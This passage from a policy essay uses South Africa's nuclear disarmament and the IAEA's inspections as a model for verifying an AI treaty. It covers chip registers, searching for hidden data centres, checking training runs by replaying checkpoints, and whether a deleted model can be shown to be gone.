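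A state that declared smuggled chips would also reveal how it got them and expose its suppliers. South Africa likewise refused to name its uranium suppliers. Inspectors may therefore have to accept a state's list of chips without learning where they came from, even though that information would let them check whether the list is complete.

In one respect, old gaps in the records matter less for chips than for uranium. If South Africa had hidden HEU in 1980, that HEU would still work in a bomb today. Data centres usually replace AI chips after a few years, and each generation is much faster than the last. A state that hid chips in 2024 and could not add to them would fall behind the frontier, although it could still exceed a fixed limit such as 10^24 operations.

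### Searching for undeclared sites

A state that has kept chips off its register needs somewhere to run them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips alone, because servers, network and cooling need power too. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the hidden site with 10,000 chips would draw about 14 megawatts. Newer chips need less power for the same work. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025.

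Fourteen megawatts would supply about 11,000 American homes, but it is modest by industrial standards. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter that produces 300,000 tonnes a year draws about 480 megawatts, more than 30 times as much as the hidden site. The world's AI chips together need over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Inspectors could not tell the hidden site from a medium-sized factory by its electricity use alone.

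A satellite might distinguish them. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which its cooling equipment releases outside, where thermal cameras can detect it. A large site also needs a substation and heavy transmission lines. A state could bury the lines, but Scher and colleagues point out that the digging would be slow and visible. They think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the example is near the limit.

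The table covers sizes below that. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and the ratings are those Scher and colleagues give for foreign inspectors. Their training times assume each chip sustains about 10^15 operations per second, two and a half times the rate in the example above.

| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Power drawn | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Satellite images | Power monitoring | When authorities should have found it |
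|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Little use | Day 10 |
| 100 | 140 kW | 4 months | Little use | Little use | Day 100 |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | Little use | Little use | Year 2 |

A site with 1,000 chips could break the treaty's limit in 12 days, and a foreign government would have little chance of noticing it from above. The last column also conflicts with the treaty text. The treaty gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 chips, but the paper's timetable allows two years for the smallest.

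For small sites, inspectors would have to rely on tracing who bought servers, transformers and cooling equipment, and where they were delivered. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for foreign inspectors at every size down to 16 chips. They would add spot checks of sales records, surveillance of the black market and repair shops, and interviews with the people who build and maintain data centres. A visit to a suspicious site would normally settle whether it was a data centre, since rows of server racks and cooling units are hard to mistake for anything else.

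A state could also hide chips in a plant that has an innocent reason to use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter and desalination plant to make sure nobody has converted it. Converting part of a plant could be enough. A smelter that cut its metal production by three percent could power a 14-megawatt data hall without changing its total electricity use, so inspectors would have to compare its metal output with its power consumption, much as the IAEA compared the Y-Plant's output with its electricity records.

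Scher and Thiergart are less confident in the search for secret data centres. They think it might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but otherwise they expect it to be too easy to hide AI chips among other computers. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards and using the search for data centres as a supplement. This advice is sound for new chips, but the evidence on smuggling weakens it for chips already sold, because the chain of records for those chips has broken.

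Spreading the work over many sites makes hiding easier still. Twenty buildings with 500 chips each would hold the same 10,000 chips and draw 0.7 megawatts apiece. But the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and links between cities are much slower than cables within one building, so the chips spend more time waiting. If utilisation fell from 40 to 10 percent, the 90-day run would take about a year, which would give inspectors longer to find at least one of the buildings. Better methods for distributed training reduce this slowdown, and MIRI warns that monitoring large data centres gives a cheating state a reason to develop them. The draft treaty tries to address this by treating chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are, but inspectors could apply that rule only to sites they had found.

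### Lawful work and moving thresholds

A chip count shows how much a state could compute but gives little evidence of what it does compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well under half of the chips then running. Most of the rest served other purposes, and even OpenAI used about half of its compute for answering users rather than for research and training. South Africa could lock its highly enriched uranium in a vault with little harm to its economy, but a state that stopped frontier AI development would want to keep nearly all its chips running. Inspectors would therefore also have to check what the declared data centres compute.

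The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without permission. Further training of an existing model would face a stricter limit of 10^23 operations, because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and many of those are public. Inspectors cannot recall the public models, but they could stop anyone from improving them much.

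These limits would leave a wide margin for verifying that a state had given up frontier AI, since the largest training runs of 2025 were about 260 times the banned size. The same limits would do little to help verify that a state had ended its military AI programme, because sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, and training a model to recognise vehicles in drone footage can take far fewer.

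The margin for frontier AI shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, the 260-fold margin would disappear in about five years, and a training run within the legal limit could then produce a model as capable as the best of 2025. The number of chips a hidden site needed to match a 2025 frontier run in 90 days would fall from 84,000 to about 9,300 after two years and 1,000 after four. Over the four years, its power use would fall from about 118 megawatts to less than 1.5, too little for satellites to find the site reliably.

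Other evidence suggests that the rate is uncertain and depends on what one counts as an algorithm. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little less than twofold a year. Frontier progress may have been faster, because the largest of these runs used 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of a frontier run, and leading companies keep their best methods private. The result matters for verification because a state could keep collecting and filtering text after it had stopped all large training runs, and counting chips would not reveal this.

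Progress also seems to have sped up in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record, in November, of how well its models predict text they have not seen. Developers use this measure, called loss, to judge a model after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Lower loss means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the published figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. They found that the logarithm of the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

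Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, the company fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used chips it already had for larger runs. A chip count would pick up the larger runs but miss the accumulated research. If gw is right, a state could stop training for two years, let its researchers keep working, and regain much of the lost ground in its first large run afterwards.

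Pretraining loss also misses some of the progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where he is chief scientist, and noted that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A state could therefore improve a finished model considerably without changing its pretraining loss, which is one reason the draft treaty limits further training separately.

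To offset better algorithms, the treaty would lower its limits over time and restrict research on new methods. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change a limit at once for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. In July 2026, when the draft appeared in conference proceedings, Scher and colleagues still judged that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. Each reduction in the limits would bring smaller clusters under the rules and make the search harder. Officials would also need to know how much compute the newest methods require, and private companies hold most of that knowledge. OpenAI measured its loss on private code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

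## Records kept, records destroyed, and whether a deleted model can be proved deleted

Counting chips shows how much a state could compute, but inspectors would need records to learn what it did compute. In South Africa, the operating logs of the Y-Plant supported the uranium accounts, but officials had destroyed most of the weapons programme's own archive before de Klerk invited the inspectors in. The inspectors had to work from a small set of files that the weapon makers had kept for them. Many people nonetheless remember South Africa as the country that opened its archive and proved its case with documents. Harris notes in *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy* that commentators frequently cited it as exemplary during the debate over Iraq's weapons.

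### What South Africa destroyed and what it kept

The plan for dismantling the bombs included destroying the design information. By 23 March 1993, officials had shredded most of the classified documents, which ranged from technical drawings to government policy. The next day de Klerk promised inspectors "full access to the facilities and the records of facilities", as the Los Angeles Times reported, but the only records he could show them were those that had not been destroyed.

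Officials had a good reason to destroy bomb drawings, which would help anyone who stole them. But the Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that the apartheid government had also systematically destroyed other state records, with the Cabinet's approval, to keep its secrets from its democratic successor. The commission was investigating human rights violations, so its finding doesn't settle why officials destroyed the nuclear papers. Some policy documents survived, including Cabinet minutes and de Klerk's signed order to dismantle the weapons, the Republic of South Africa's *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990).

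The destruction was also less thorough than the government claimed. *South Africa*, a brief written during the 1993 inspections, reports the government's assertion that it had destroyed every component, drawing and piece of software. Kelley describes a much more haphazard process. The engineers who did the work, at the Armscor factory where the bombs were made, known as Circle, concentrated on mechanical parts. They paid little attention to computers, computer codes or the records of the Atomic Energy Corporation, which Armscor did not control. Staff rewrote some documents to remove the secrets and keep the commercially useful knowledge. One drawing from the research on implosion bombs, a more advanced type that squeezes the uranium with explosives, ended up in a sales brochure for a milling machine.

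Circle did deliberately keep one set of papers, the full manufacturing file for each bomb, so that outsiders would have tangible evidence that the programme had existed. The files recorded dates of manufacture, departures from the specification and maintenance. Circle also kept important parts from each bomb, marked with identification numbers. In the PNNL conversations, Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA team, recalls spending about four days in a vault matching the papers to the parts and finding that the numbers agreed. The files were in Afrikaans, so he brought a Norwegian colleague who had lived in a Dutch-speaking town and could follow them.

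This check confirmed that the declared bombs had existed and that the surviving parts came from them. It could not have exposed an eighth bomb, because a state hiding one would have left out its file. Only the uranium accounts gave any protection against that.

There was less evidence of destruction than of manufacture. Kelley writes that the files also covered each device's destruction, but the IAEA found only brief handwritten lists of the parts taken out of the deliverable bombs. South Africa said it had kept no record of dismantling the components of the 1979 demonstration device, one of the six completed bombs. Only the uranium parts had detailed dismantling records.

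The IAEA recommended that South Africa keep its remaining archive for three months, in case questions came up, and then destroy it. Perricos says his team loaded the programme's papers into trucks, drove them into the desert and burned them, because whoever held those records would be "ready to do it all over again". He also admits that nobody could guarantee there were no copies. The papers that best proved South Africa had built and dismantled its bombs were also the most useful for building more. A state giving up AI would face the same conflict over its training records.

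### What the auditor saw

De Klerk had appointed Wynand Mouton, a retired physics professor, as independent auditor. Stumpf says Mouton's task was to audit the entire dismantling process. According to Kelley, Mouton largely limited himself to checking that the HEU came out of the weapons and went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation, and he did that well. He did not oversee the destruction of the other components or of the technical documents on physics and engineering.

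Both accounts can be true if Stumpf is describing the appointment and Kelley is describing the work. Where they conflict, Kelley is the better witness because he saw the remains in 1993, whereas Stumpf chaired the committee whose work Mouton was checking.

Mouton, the auditor, observed the most important step, the removal of the uranium, without which a bomb can't explode. But the IAEA could check that step independently two years later by auditing the transfer records and measuring the returned metal. No outsider saw the drawings shredded or the gun barrels cut up, and nobody could observe those steps afterwards. According to Kelley's chronology, Mouton declared the programme "certifiably destroyed" on 23 March 1993, the day before de Klerk's speech, a claim that went well beyond what he had observed.

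### Whether the bombs were gone by 1991

Accounts of the programme also disagree about when South Africa dismantled the weapons. Stumpf says the work was essentially complete by the end of June 1991. Kelley (2020) says that workers removed the uranium in 1991 but kept the rest of each weapon in one piece as a "hedge", in case the government wanted to restart the programme. In his account, the decision to take the weapons apart came only in 1993. According to the summary of his 2023 study, however, South Africa had secretly dismantled the devices by 1991.

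Other evidence supports the later date for much of the hardware. The Institute for Science and International Security, whose account draws on interviews with Armscor officials, says that the major non-nuclear parts, detailed drawings and photographs still existed after the uranium had been removed. Destruction of many of these items began in 1992, and work on the less important parts continued into 1994. The IAEA found the dismantling "nearly completed" in April 1993. By all accounts, the last HEU had been removed from the weapons by 6 September 1991, so the dispute is mostly about whether a bomb counts as dismantled once its uranium is out. Kelley is the only source for the claim that South Africa deliberately kept the empty weapons as a hedge.

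Keeping the weapon bodies would have shortened the time South Africa needed to rebuild its weapons. With the bodies intact, it would have had to cast and machine new uranium cores, which might have taken weeks or months. Without them, it would also have had to rebuild the gun barrels, arming systems and safety mechanisms that Circle's engineers had worked on for years. From November 1991, though, inspectors were visiting about once a month, and the uranium was in a declared store. To rearm, South Africa would first have had to remove uranium secretly from that store, which the inspectors were well placed to notice.

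### How the IAEA lost its own files

Outsiders might have settled some of these questions from the IAEA's field notes, photographs and daily reports, but the agency lost most of these records and a clerk destroyed others. This was partly the result of a security decision. The IAEA had resented outside control of its inspections in Iraq, where governments received copies of its findings, so it ran the South African visits alone, told the team not to share results with member states, and locked everything up in Vienna. Kelley once sent the American ambassador a short note that the work was going well, and her mission returned it with a reminder that there was to be no correspondence.

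That protected the bomb designs, but it also meant nobody else had a copy. Offices moved, people retired, and the files disappeared. Perricos says his notes went to the director general, who had them put in a safe, and that he has no idea what happened to them after that.

Copies of the findings from Iraq went to the United Nations in New York and to the five permanent members of the Security Council. The last leader of the nuclear inspection team there also digitised as much as he could of a collection that included about 15,000 photographs and 50,000 telexes. Kelley writes that those files are still accessible. Historians can therefore re-examine the inspection of Iraq, which did not cooperate, far better than that of South Africa, which did. For South Africa, they depend on short official summaries and the memories of a few participants, who don't always agree.

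### What Iraq's missing evidence cost

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council required it to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons work and its longer-range missiles, and to let international inspectors remove or destroy what they found. Iraq instead hid a large part of its arsenal, then secretly destroyed much of it that summer and kept few records of the destruction.

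Inspectors soon learned not to trust Iraq's declarations. Its first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only activities the IAEA already monitored. In September 1991 a team acting on American intelligence raided two office buildings before dawn to look for documents. Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors keep what they seized at the first building. At the second, the next day, the inspectors refused to give up the papers, and Iraq let them leave only after a stand-off of several days. The team had meanwhile smuggled out two progress reports that explicitly described the weapons programme and guided the inspections for years.

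In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the military head of the former nuclear weapons programme, defected to Jordan. The Iraqi body that dealt with the inspectors then handed over another large batch of files, which the government had withheld. Relations improved, and Kelley describes the next three years as cooperative. But the files also showed that Iraq had been hiding documents for four years, so inspectors had good reason to doubt its claims that other papers no longer existed.

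Destroying weapons in secret made that doubt very hard to remove. If a state is known to have built 100 bombs and can show the remains of only 60, the other 40 may have been destroyed or hidden, and a search that finds nothing doesn't settle which. In 2002 and 2003, Iraqi officials were cooperating energetically but still could not document what had happened to some of the weapons of 1991. Governments that already suspected Iraq treated the gaps as signs of hidden stocks. After the American-led invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American search effort, found no such stocks. Kelley writes that it also confirmed virtually all of the IAEA's findings that Iraq had no nuclear programme.

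Better records might not have prevented the Iraq war. Early in 2003, inspectors examined the files of an Iraqi trading company that had ordered aluminium tubes, which the United States had presented as parts for uranium centrifuges. The specifications in the orders exactly matched the casings of an Italian rocket, and the tubes were cheap, but the invasion still went ahead.

The inspectors had added to the gaps themselves. Fearing that their mission might end within months, they destroyed centrifuge parts before studying them, and lost the evidence of how Iraq's designs had developed. They also blew up buildings without learning what experiments had been done there. When they later asked about one of these buildings, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was if they had blown it up. The first of Kelley's six lessons for future inspectors is therefore not to destroy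 evidence before it can be thoroughly analyzed.

South Africa destroyed its nuclear weapons in secret, along with most of its records, before anyone could check them. Inspectors believed it had disarmed largely because they could account for the uranium it had produced. This kind of accounting doesn't work for biological weapons, because a laboratory can regrow its bacteria from a single vial. It doesn't work for AI models either, since their weights are even easier to copy.

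### The records an AI programme leaves

An AI programme produces far more records than a bomb programme. The table lists the main kinds and who else is likely to have a copy of each.

| Record | What inspectors could learn from it | Who outside the programme may hold a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip logs, listing which job ran on which chips and when | How much compute each job used | The cloud company, if the chips were rented |
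| Training logs, with settings, data, error measurements and saved versions of the weights | How the developer produced a particular model | Usually nobody |
| Code history, with the author and date of every change | Who worked on what, and whether work continued | The company hosting the code, if there is one |
| Purchases of chips, servers, electricity, data and rented compute | The size and timing of the programme | Suppliers, banks and power companies |
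| Payroll | Who worked there and when they left | Banks and tax offices |

Copies held elsewhere are valuable because a state would have to falsify those too. Iraq's buyers dealt with foreign suppliers in English, and inspectors worked out the smuggling routes from tens of thousands of pages of telexes, brochures and purchase orders. Records of support services can also help. Kelley found reports by the safety department of the Iraqi nuclear programme especially useful, because that department had provided firefighting equipment to all the sites. A contract to maintain cooling equipment might reveal an undeclared data centre in the same way.

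These records would help more with frontier AI than with military AI. Large training runs leave large bills and long chip logs, often held by private companies. A small targeting model leaves few such records, and the documents that would reveal its purpose, such as contracts and test reports, are mostly secret and held by the defence ministry under suspicion.

Digital records are also easier to forge than South Africa's paper logs, whose ink forensic laboratories could date. The owner of a computer file can give it any date. One remedy is to hand over a digest, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the digest, and it is practically impossible to construct a second file with the same digest. A developer that gives inspectors a digest of its logs at the end of each day can keep the logs secret but cannot later rewrite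 them without detection. This works only from the day the digests start, so a state that began handing them over after its renunciation would prove nothing about the years before.

Old files can also become unreadable. The documents seized in Iraq included 8-inch floppy disks that the inspectors had no machine to read, and they eventually contracted an Iraqi government body to extract and translate the contents. Training records would become hard to check even sooner, because checking them properly requires the original code, the original data and preferably the same type of chip.

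### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

A training log could be fiction. The developer might write down a harmless run that never took place to cover for a forbidden one on the same chips. Inspectors can test for this because training is a sequence of small calculations, each of which starts from the result of the one before:

W(t+1) = f(W(t), D(t))

W(t) is the full set of weights after step t, D(t) is the batch of data used in that step, and f is the training code. Developers regularly save the state of the run as checkpoints, partly so that they can resume after a crash. An inspector can load one, run the recorded code on the recorded data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If it does, the developer carried out that stretch of the computation, or something very close to it.

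The inspector can repeat a random sample of the run instead of all of it, just as a random sample works for chips on a register. If a run has 10,000 stretches between checkpoints and 5 percent are false, repeating 60 of them would expose at least one of the false ones about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^60) and use 0.6 percent of the original compute. For a run of 2.6 × 10^26 operations, the scale of the largest in 2025, the sample would take about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, or four to five days on 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed.

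Storage is a bigger burden. A checkpoint must hold more than the model's weights for training to resume from it, so each one takes up roughly 10 terabytes for a trillion-weight model, and 10,000 would fill 100,000 terabytes. The developer could save a tenth as many checkpoints, but each stretch of training between them would then be ten times as long, and the check would use 6 percent of the original compute.

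The match is also rarely exact. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a slightly different order changes the last digits, and inspectors have to accept results that are close. A forger can exploit that tolerance, and computer scientists have constructed false records that pass early versions of such tests. Digests handed over during the run make forgery harder, because the forger has to commit to each checkpoint before learning which parts of the run the inspector will choose.

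All this shows whether a declared run is genuine. To find undeclared runs, inspectors would need to sample the chip logs, choosing random chips at random hours and repeating the work recorded for them. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in about three days, or roughly 3 percent of its time over 90 days. A hundred random samples would have about a 95 percent chance of including a false entry. The method fails if the state runs the forbidden work on chips that inspectors don't know about, so it depends on a complete chip register. Sampling also can't identify a military purpose, since repeating a run that trains a model to recognise trucks gives the same result whether the model is for traffic cameras or drones.

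### A data centre that both sides trust

To repeat part of a training run, an inspector needs the code, data and weights, which developers most want to keep secret because anyone who has them can continue the training. South Africa was able to solve this problem by burning the files after four days of checking, but a digital file can be copied in minutes without removing the original.

Researchers at the University of Oxford have proposed a mutually verified data centre, which the inspected state and the states checking it would both examine until each was satisfied that the other had not tampered with it. The developer could send its records there, the machines would repeat the chosen stretches, and only the results would leave the building. Sixty results of "match" or "no match" would reveal almost nothing about a file of several terabytes. Both sides would have to inspect the chips, software,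 cabling and walls, since the developer would worry about hidden transmitters and the inspectors about machines rigged to report a match.

From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to verify cuts in nuclear material from weapons without revealing how the weapons were made. Engineers built "information barriers", devices that measured an object and reported a conclusion without showing the measurements. Kelley writes that the system's loopholes might have been acceptable to Russia and the United States, but that the risk of leaking designs to inspectors from other countries was judged too great. The participants declared the project a success but never used the system. An AI version would probably be easier to agree on between two rivals that already have comparable models than in an international inspectorate with staff from a hundred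 countries.

### Why deleting a model proves little

A state that renounced frontier AI might offer to delete its best models, as South Africa melted down its bombs. Inspectors could watch technicians wipe or shred the drives, but that wouldn't rule out a copy elsewhere. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy the one-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model in about 13 minutes. The copy is identical, and the original shows no sign of having been copied. A uranium balance works because the same metal can't be in two places, which isn't true of a file.

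Weapons inspectors have already faced this problem with paper documents. In 2004, Libya gave up a set of bomb drawings from Pakistan, and Kelley, who reviewed them, says it is impossible to know whether they were the only copies. After the invasion of Iraq, a US Army team posted captured documents online, including unredacted parts of an Iraqi declaration that contained sensitive information on bomb design. The IAEA's Iraq office had them taken down, but it is unclear how many people had already copied them.

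A deleted model fails the IAEA's test for destroyed bomb parts if a single copy survives, because restoring that copy takes minutes and training the model again takes months. Checkpoints from an unfinished training run also need to be deleted. A developer that stopped on day 80 of a 90-day run and kept the last checkpoint could finish in ten days, much as South Africa could have refilled its empty bombs.

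Inspectors could still compare the state's list of copies with the storage systems' logs, which normally record large transfers, and ask about any copy missing from the list. The digest of each deleted model would let them recognise an exact copy if one turned up later. It would not identify a copy that someone had trained further, because any change to the weights changes the digest. To identify such a copy, inspectors could keep a random sample of, say, a million of the model's trillion weights, which would be useless for running the model but would probably be enough to recognise a version trained from it.

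Inspectors could also watch for use of the model, because its weights can't be used until someone loads them onto chips. This works well against a state that wants to offer the model to millions of people or train a successor, since both take thousands of chips, but it works badly against a small secret user. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the one-terabyte model, and the draft treaty described earlier would register only clusters larger than 16. An intelligence service could therefore run a supposedly deleted model for a few analysts on a cluster it never had to declare. This makes deletion weakest as evidence that the state is keeping its military promise.

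Keeping one declared copy under seal might be more convincing than claiming to have none. The state could encrypt the weights and split the key with the inspectors, so that neither could open the file alone. South Africa used a similar rule for its bombs. Both halves of a weapon could leave the vault at Circle at the same time only after three ministers and the head of government had each entered part of the code. A sealed copy would let inspectors compare a suspicious model with the whole original rather than a sample of it. It would not rule out a hidden copy, and the state could regain the capability sooner if the arrangement broke down.

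Before deleting anything, the state would have to freeze its logs, hand over the digests, list every machine that had stored the weights, and let inspectors use the checkpoints to repeat samples of its training runs. If it deleted everything first to show its sincerity, it would also destroy the only evidence of what it had trained.

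## What inspectors were allowed to see

Frozen logs are of little use to inspectors who cannot enter the buildings where engineers produced them. South Africa let the IAEA in from the start, but for the first 16 months its officials gave misleading explanations of what the inspectors saw. After de Klerk's speech on 24 March 1993, the explanations became much more truthful, and the inspectors could also visit the places where Armscor had made the bombs.

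### Open doors and cover stories

Neville Whiting, a former safeguards manager at the Atomic Energy Corporation, recalls that IAEA inspectors were in South Africa almost continuously between 1991 and 1993. VCDNP, a Vienna research centre, published his account in *Understanding South Africa's Past Nuclear Weapons Programme* (2015), a summary of a panel discussion it hosted. By September 1993 the inspectors had completed 22 missions and more than 150 inspections of individual sites. In its 1992 report, the IAEA said the authorities had opened every place its team had asked to see.

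In practice, the team could ask to see only the places it knew about. Apart from a uranium-ore works and the Vastrap range, every site it visited before that report belonged to the Atomic Energy Corporation. It had not visited Circle, the Armscor factory that built five of the six bombs. Kelley places it eight kilometres from Pelindaba, in a hollow in the middle of a vehicle-testing ground. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the sign at the turn-off said "Workshop", and an embankment hid the building from the nearest road. Its designers had disguised the holes that would vent an accidental explosion as ventilation ducts.

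The inspectors did better where they had outside information. Western intelligence told the IAEA about Building 5000, in a valley away from the main Pelindaba complex, and South Africa agreed to a visit. The team found it empty except for some waste and old equipment. Officials said that a reactor group had used it as a "general purpose critical facility", a place for chain-reaction experiments, and had abandoned it in the early 1980s. They did not say that engineers had brought HEU to a brief chain reaction there in the late 1970s to check that the bomb would work. The label "general purpose" also overstated its use, because an official later told the Institute for Science and International Security that nobody had loaded the facility with HEU again, even for civilian experiments.

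Kelley writes that at Vastrap the South Africans passed off the shed over the test shaft as a garage and hid the top of the shaft under a stand for draining engine oil. He dates this to 1993, but the IAEA had already described the building in September 1992, so inspectors probably heard some version of the story during the first year.

The hosts let the inspectors enter both sites and take samples, but misled them in what they said about the buildings. Stumpf told the Institute for Science and International Security that the government had feared an earlier admission would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

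### The invitation and its two exceptions

Two members of the IAEA team were at the Atomic Energy Corporation when de Klerk spoke, and the next day they visited some of the main weapons sites. South Africa then gave the agency a standing invitation, quoted by Kelley, to visit "any location or facility associated with the former nuclear weapons programme". South Africa would consider requests to visit other sites case by case. This access was much broader than under a normal safeguards agreement, but South Africa could still refuse visits to sites it said had no link to the programme.

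Both sides were wary at first. Most of the inspectors had spent almost two years in Iraq and expected lies, while the South Africans had watched the IAEA blow up buildings there. Kelley says the mood changed within a day or two, as it became clear that the South Africans would co-operate.

In 1994 South Africa gave the agency a small plough made of metal from one of the bombs. Director General Hans Blix accepted it and said he would like to keep using the standing invitation. According to the IAEA's *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation*, he also pointed out that the agency had worded its findings carefully because categorical statements were impossible in this kind of verification.

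The IAEA and South Africa had agreed on two exceptions in advance. Inspectors could not investigate foreign suppliers, including the sources of equipment, documents, computer codes and expert help. South Africa had been under sanctions, so people and companies still in the country could have faced prosecution. Inspectors also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles that would have carried the bombs. South Africa had recently reached a ceasefire in Angola and did not want to reveal information about its conventional forces.

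Kelley considers both exceptions reasonable and says they did not prevent a successful outcome. People occasionally ignored them in private conversation. Still, they deprived the IAEA of two independent checks. Suppliers' records might have shown whether South Africa had bought more than the declared programme needed. Inspectors could also have compared the number of missiles and bomb casings built for nuclear warheads with the declared number of bombs.

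The first exception came up at Somchem, an explosives and missile plant near Cape Town where the earliest bomb work had taken place. Its engineers used computer codes to model how explosives deform metal, and such modeling is also useful for designing an implosion bomb. The engineers would not even name the codes, because a foreign source had supplied them.

Inspectors also got a guarded answer when they asked about a possible nuclear test. In September 1979 an American satellite had recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, the usual signature of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Senior officials told the inspectors several times, in nearly the same words, that South Africa had never used information from any nuclear test in its weapons programme. This did not rule out that it had helped another country carry out a test. The uranium accounts were more useful than the interviews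 on this question, because the Y-Plant's records showed that South Africa probably had too little HEU for a test of its own by that date.

### What the inspectors came across

In 1993 the IAEA discovered a small bunker on an artillery range near Potchefstroom, one of the few previously unknown facilities it found. Circle had built the bunker in three months in 1985 for early work on an implosion bomb. In the most ambitious experiment there, in 1990, engineers surrounded an aluminium ball with explosive and tried to detonate the explosive at six points simultaneously. Six matching dents in the ball would have shown that the timing was right. Everyone fled when the explosion started a brush fire, and nobody ever found the ball.

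The experiment was not supposed to involve enriched uranium. But the inspectors took away a piece of shrapnel, and analysis found traces of HEU on it. This could have meant that South Africa had carried out an undeclared nuclear experiment. The inspectors asked about the test without revealing what they had found, and the South Africans explained that workers had machined the metal parts on the same lathes at Circle that they used for HEU.

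Kelley accepted this explanation, and it is a good one for such small traces. It is more convincing because the South Africans apparently did not know what they had to explain, though Kelley says only that he hopes the questions weren't leading.

At Somchem, inspectors also learned that engineers had been developing armour-piercing munitions from depleted uranium. The Atomic Energy Corporation had cast and machined the metal without telling higher authorities or putting it under safeguards. An Armscor guide and the Department of Foreign Affairs had known nothing about it and were embarrassed. Depleted uranium can't fuel a bomb of South Africa's type, so the discovery did not undermine the renunciation. But it showed that a government can make an honest declaration and still be wrong about what its own engineers are doing. The risk would be greater for a government that answered for dozens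 of private AI companies.

The most serious omission involved gas centrifuges, which could have given South Africa a second way to enrich uranium. The IAEA team did visit the centrifuge laboratories at Pelindaba in 1992, where it saw test stands, rotors (the fast-spinning tubes inside the machines) and other parts. The Atomic Energy Corporation said it had abandoned the work in 1991, and the team found that the work had stopped at every location it visited.

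Nobody followed up related work outside Pelindaba. In 1993 the managers at Somchem kept the inspectors occupied with a publicity film, part of which showed machines winding carbon fibre into tubes for missile bodies. Centrifuge makers use the same technique for rotors, so the inspectors asked to see the winding shop. The managers left the room and came back with a Foreign Affairs official, who refused because centrifuges were outside the scope of the visit. Kelley later learned that Somchem had made carbon-fibre rotors for a promising centrifuge programme. In 1993 Circle was also pressing magnets whose size and strength suited centrifuges.

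Kelley's 2023 study says that South Africa granted all the team's requests to visit industrial and scientific organisations. This conflicts with his 2020 account, in which the team's hosts at Somchem refused it access to part of the site. The two may be compatible if the later study counts sites rather than rooms. The earlier account is more specific and probably more reliable.

There is no sign that these centrifuges produced HEU for a hidden bomb. But according to Kelley, the programme's hardware and documents later disappeared, and many South Africans ended up working with the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology to Libya and Iran. He thinks a more assertive IAEA might have prevented some of this. The team had agreed to look at the declared enrichment plant and the weapons, so it had no good answer when its hosts said a workshop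 belonged to neither.

### Thirty days in South Africa, three thousand in Iraq

The IAEA put very little effort into investigating the South African weapons. Kelley was the only IAEA employee with clearance to see weapon designs, and he estimates that the weapons investigation took about 30 person-days in the field. His colleagues spent hundreds more person-days on uranium. The inspectors drove rental cars and chose their own hotels. The table compares this investigation with the two other cases he worked on.

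| | South Africa | Iraq | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | The government's invitation | Security Council resolutions after a lost war | The government's consent, after it had broken its safeguards agreement |
| Effort in the field | About 30 person-days on weapons, hundreds on uranium | About 3,000 person-days, 1991 to 1995 | About 30 person-days on weapons |
| Places open to inspectors | Sites linked to the programme, others case by case | Anywhere, at any time | About 20 sites, chosen jointly |
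| Help from foreign intelligence | A briefing by an American expert | Several days of briefing before each mission | None |
| What the state withheld | Suppliers, delivery systems, the Somchem winding shop | Complete and truthful answers, mostly until 1995 | Government orders and financial records |

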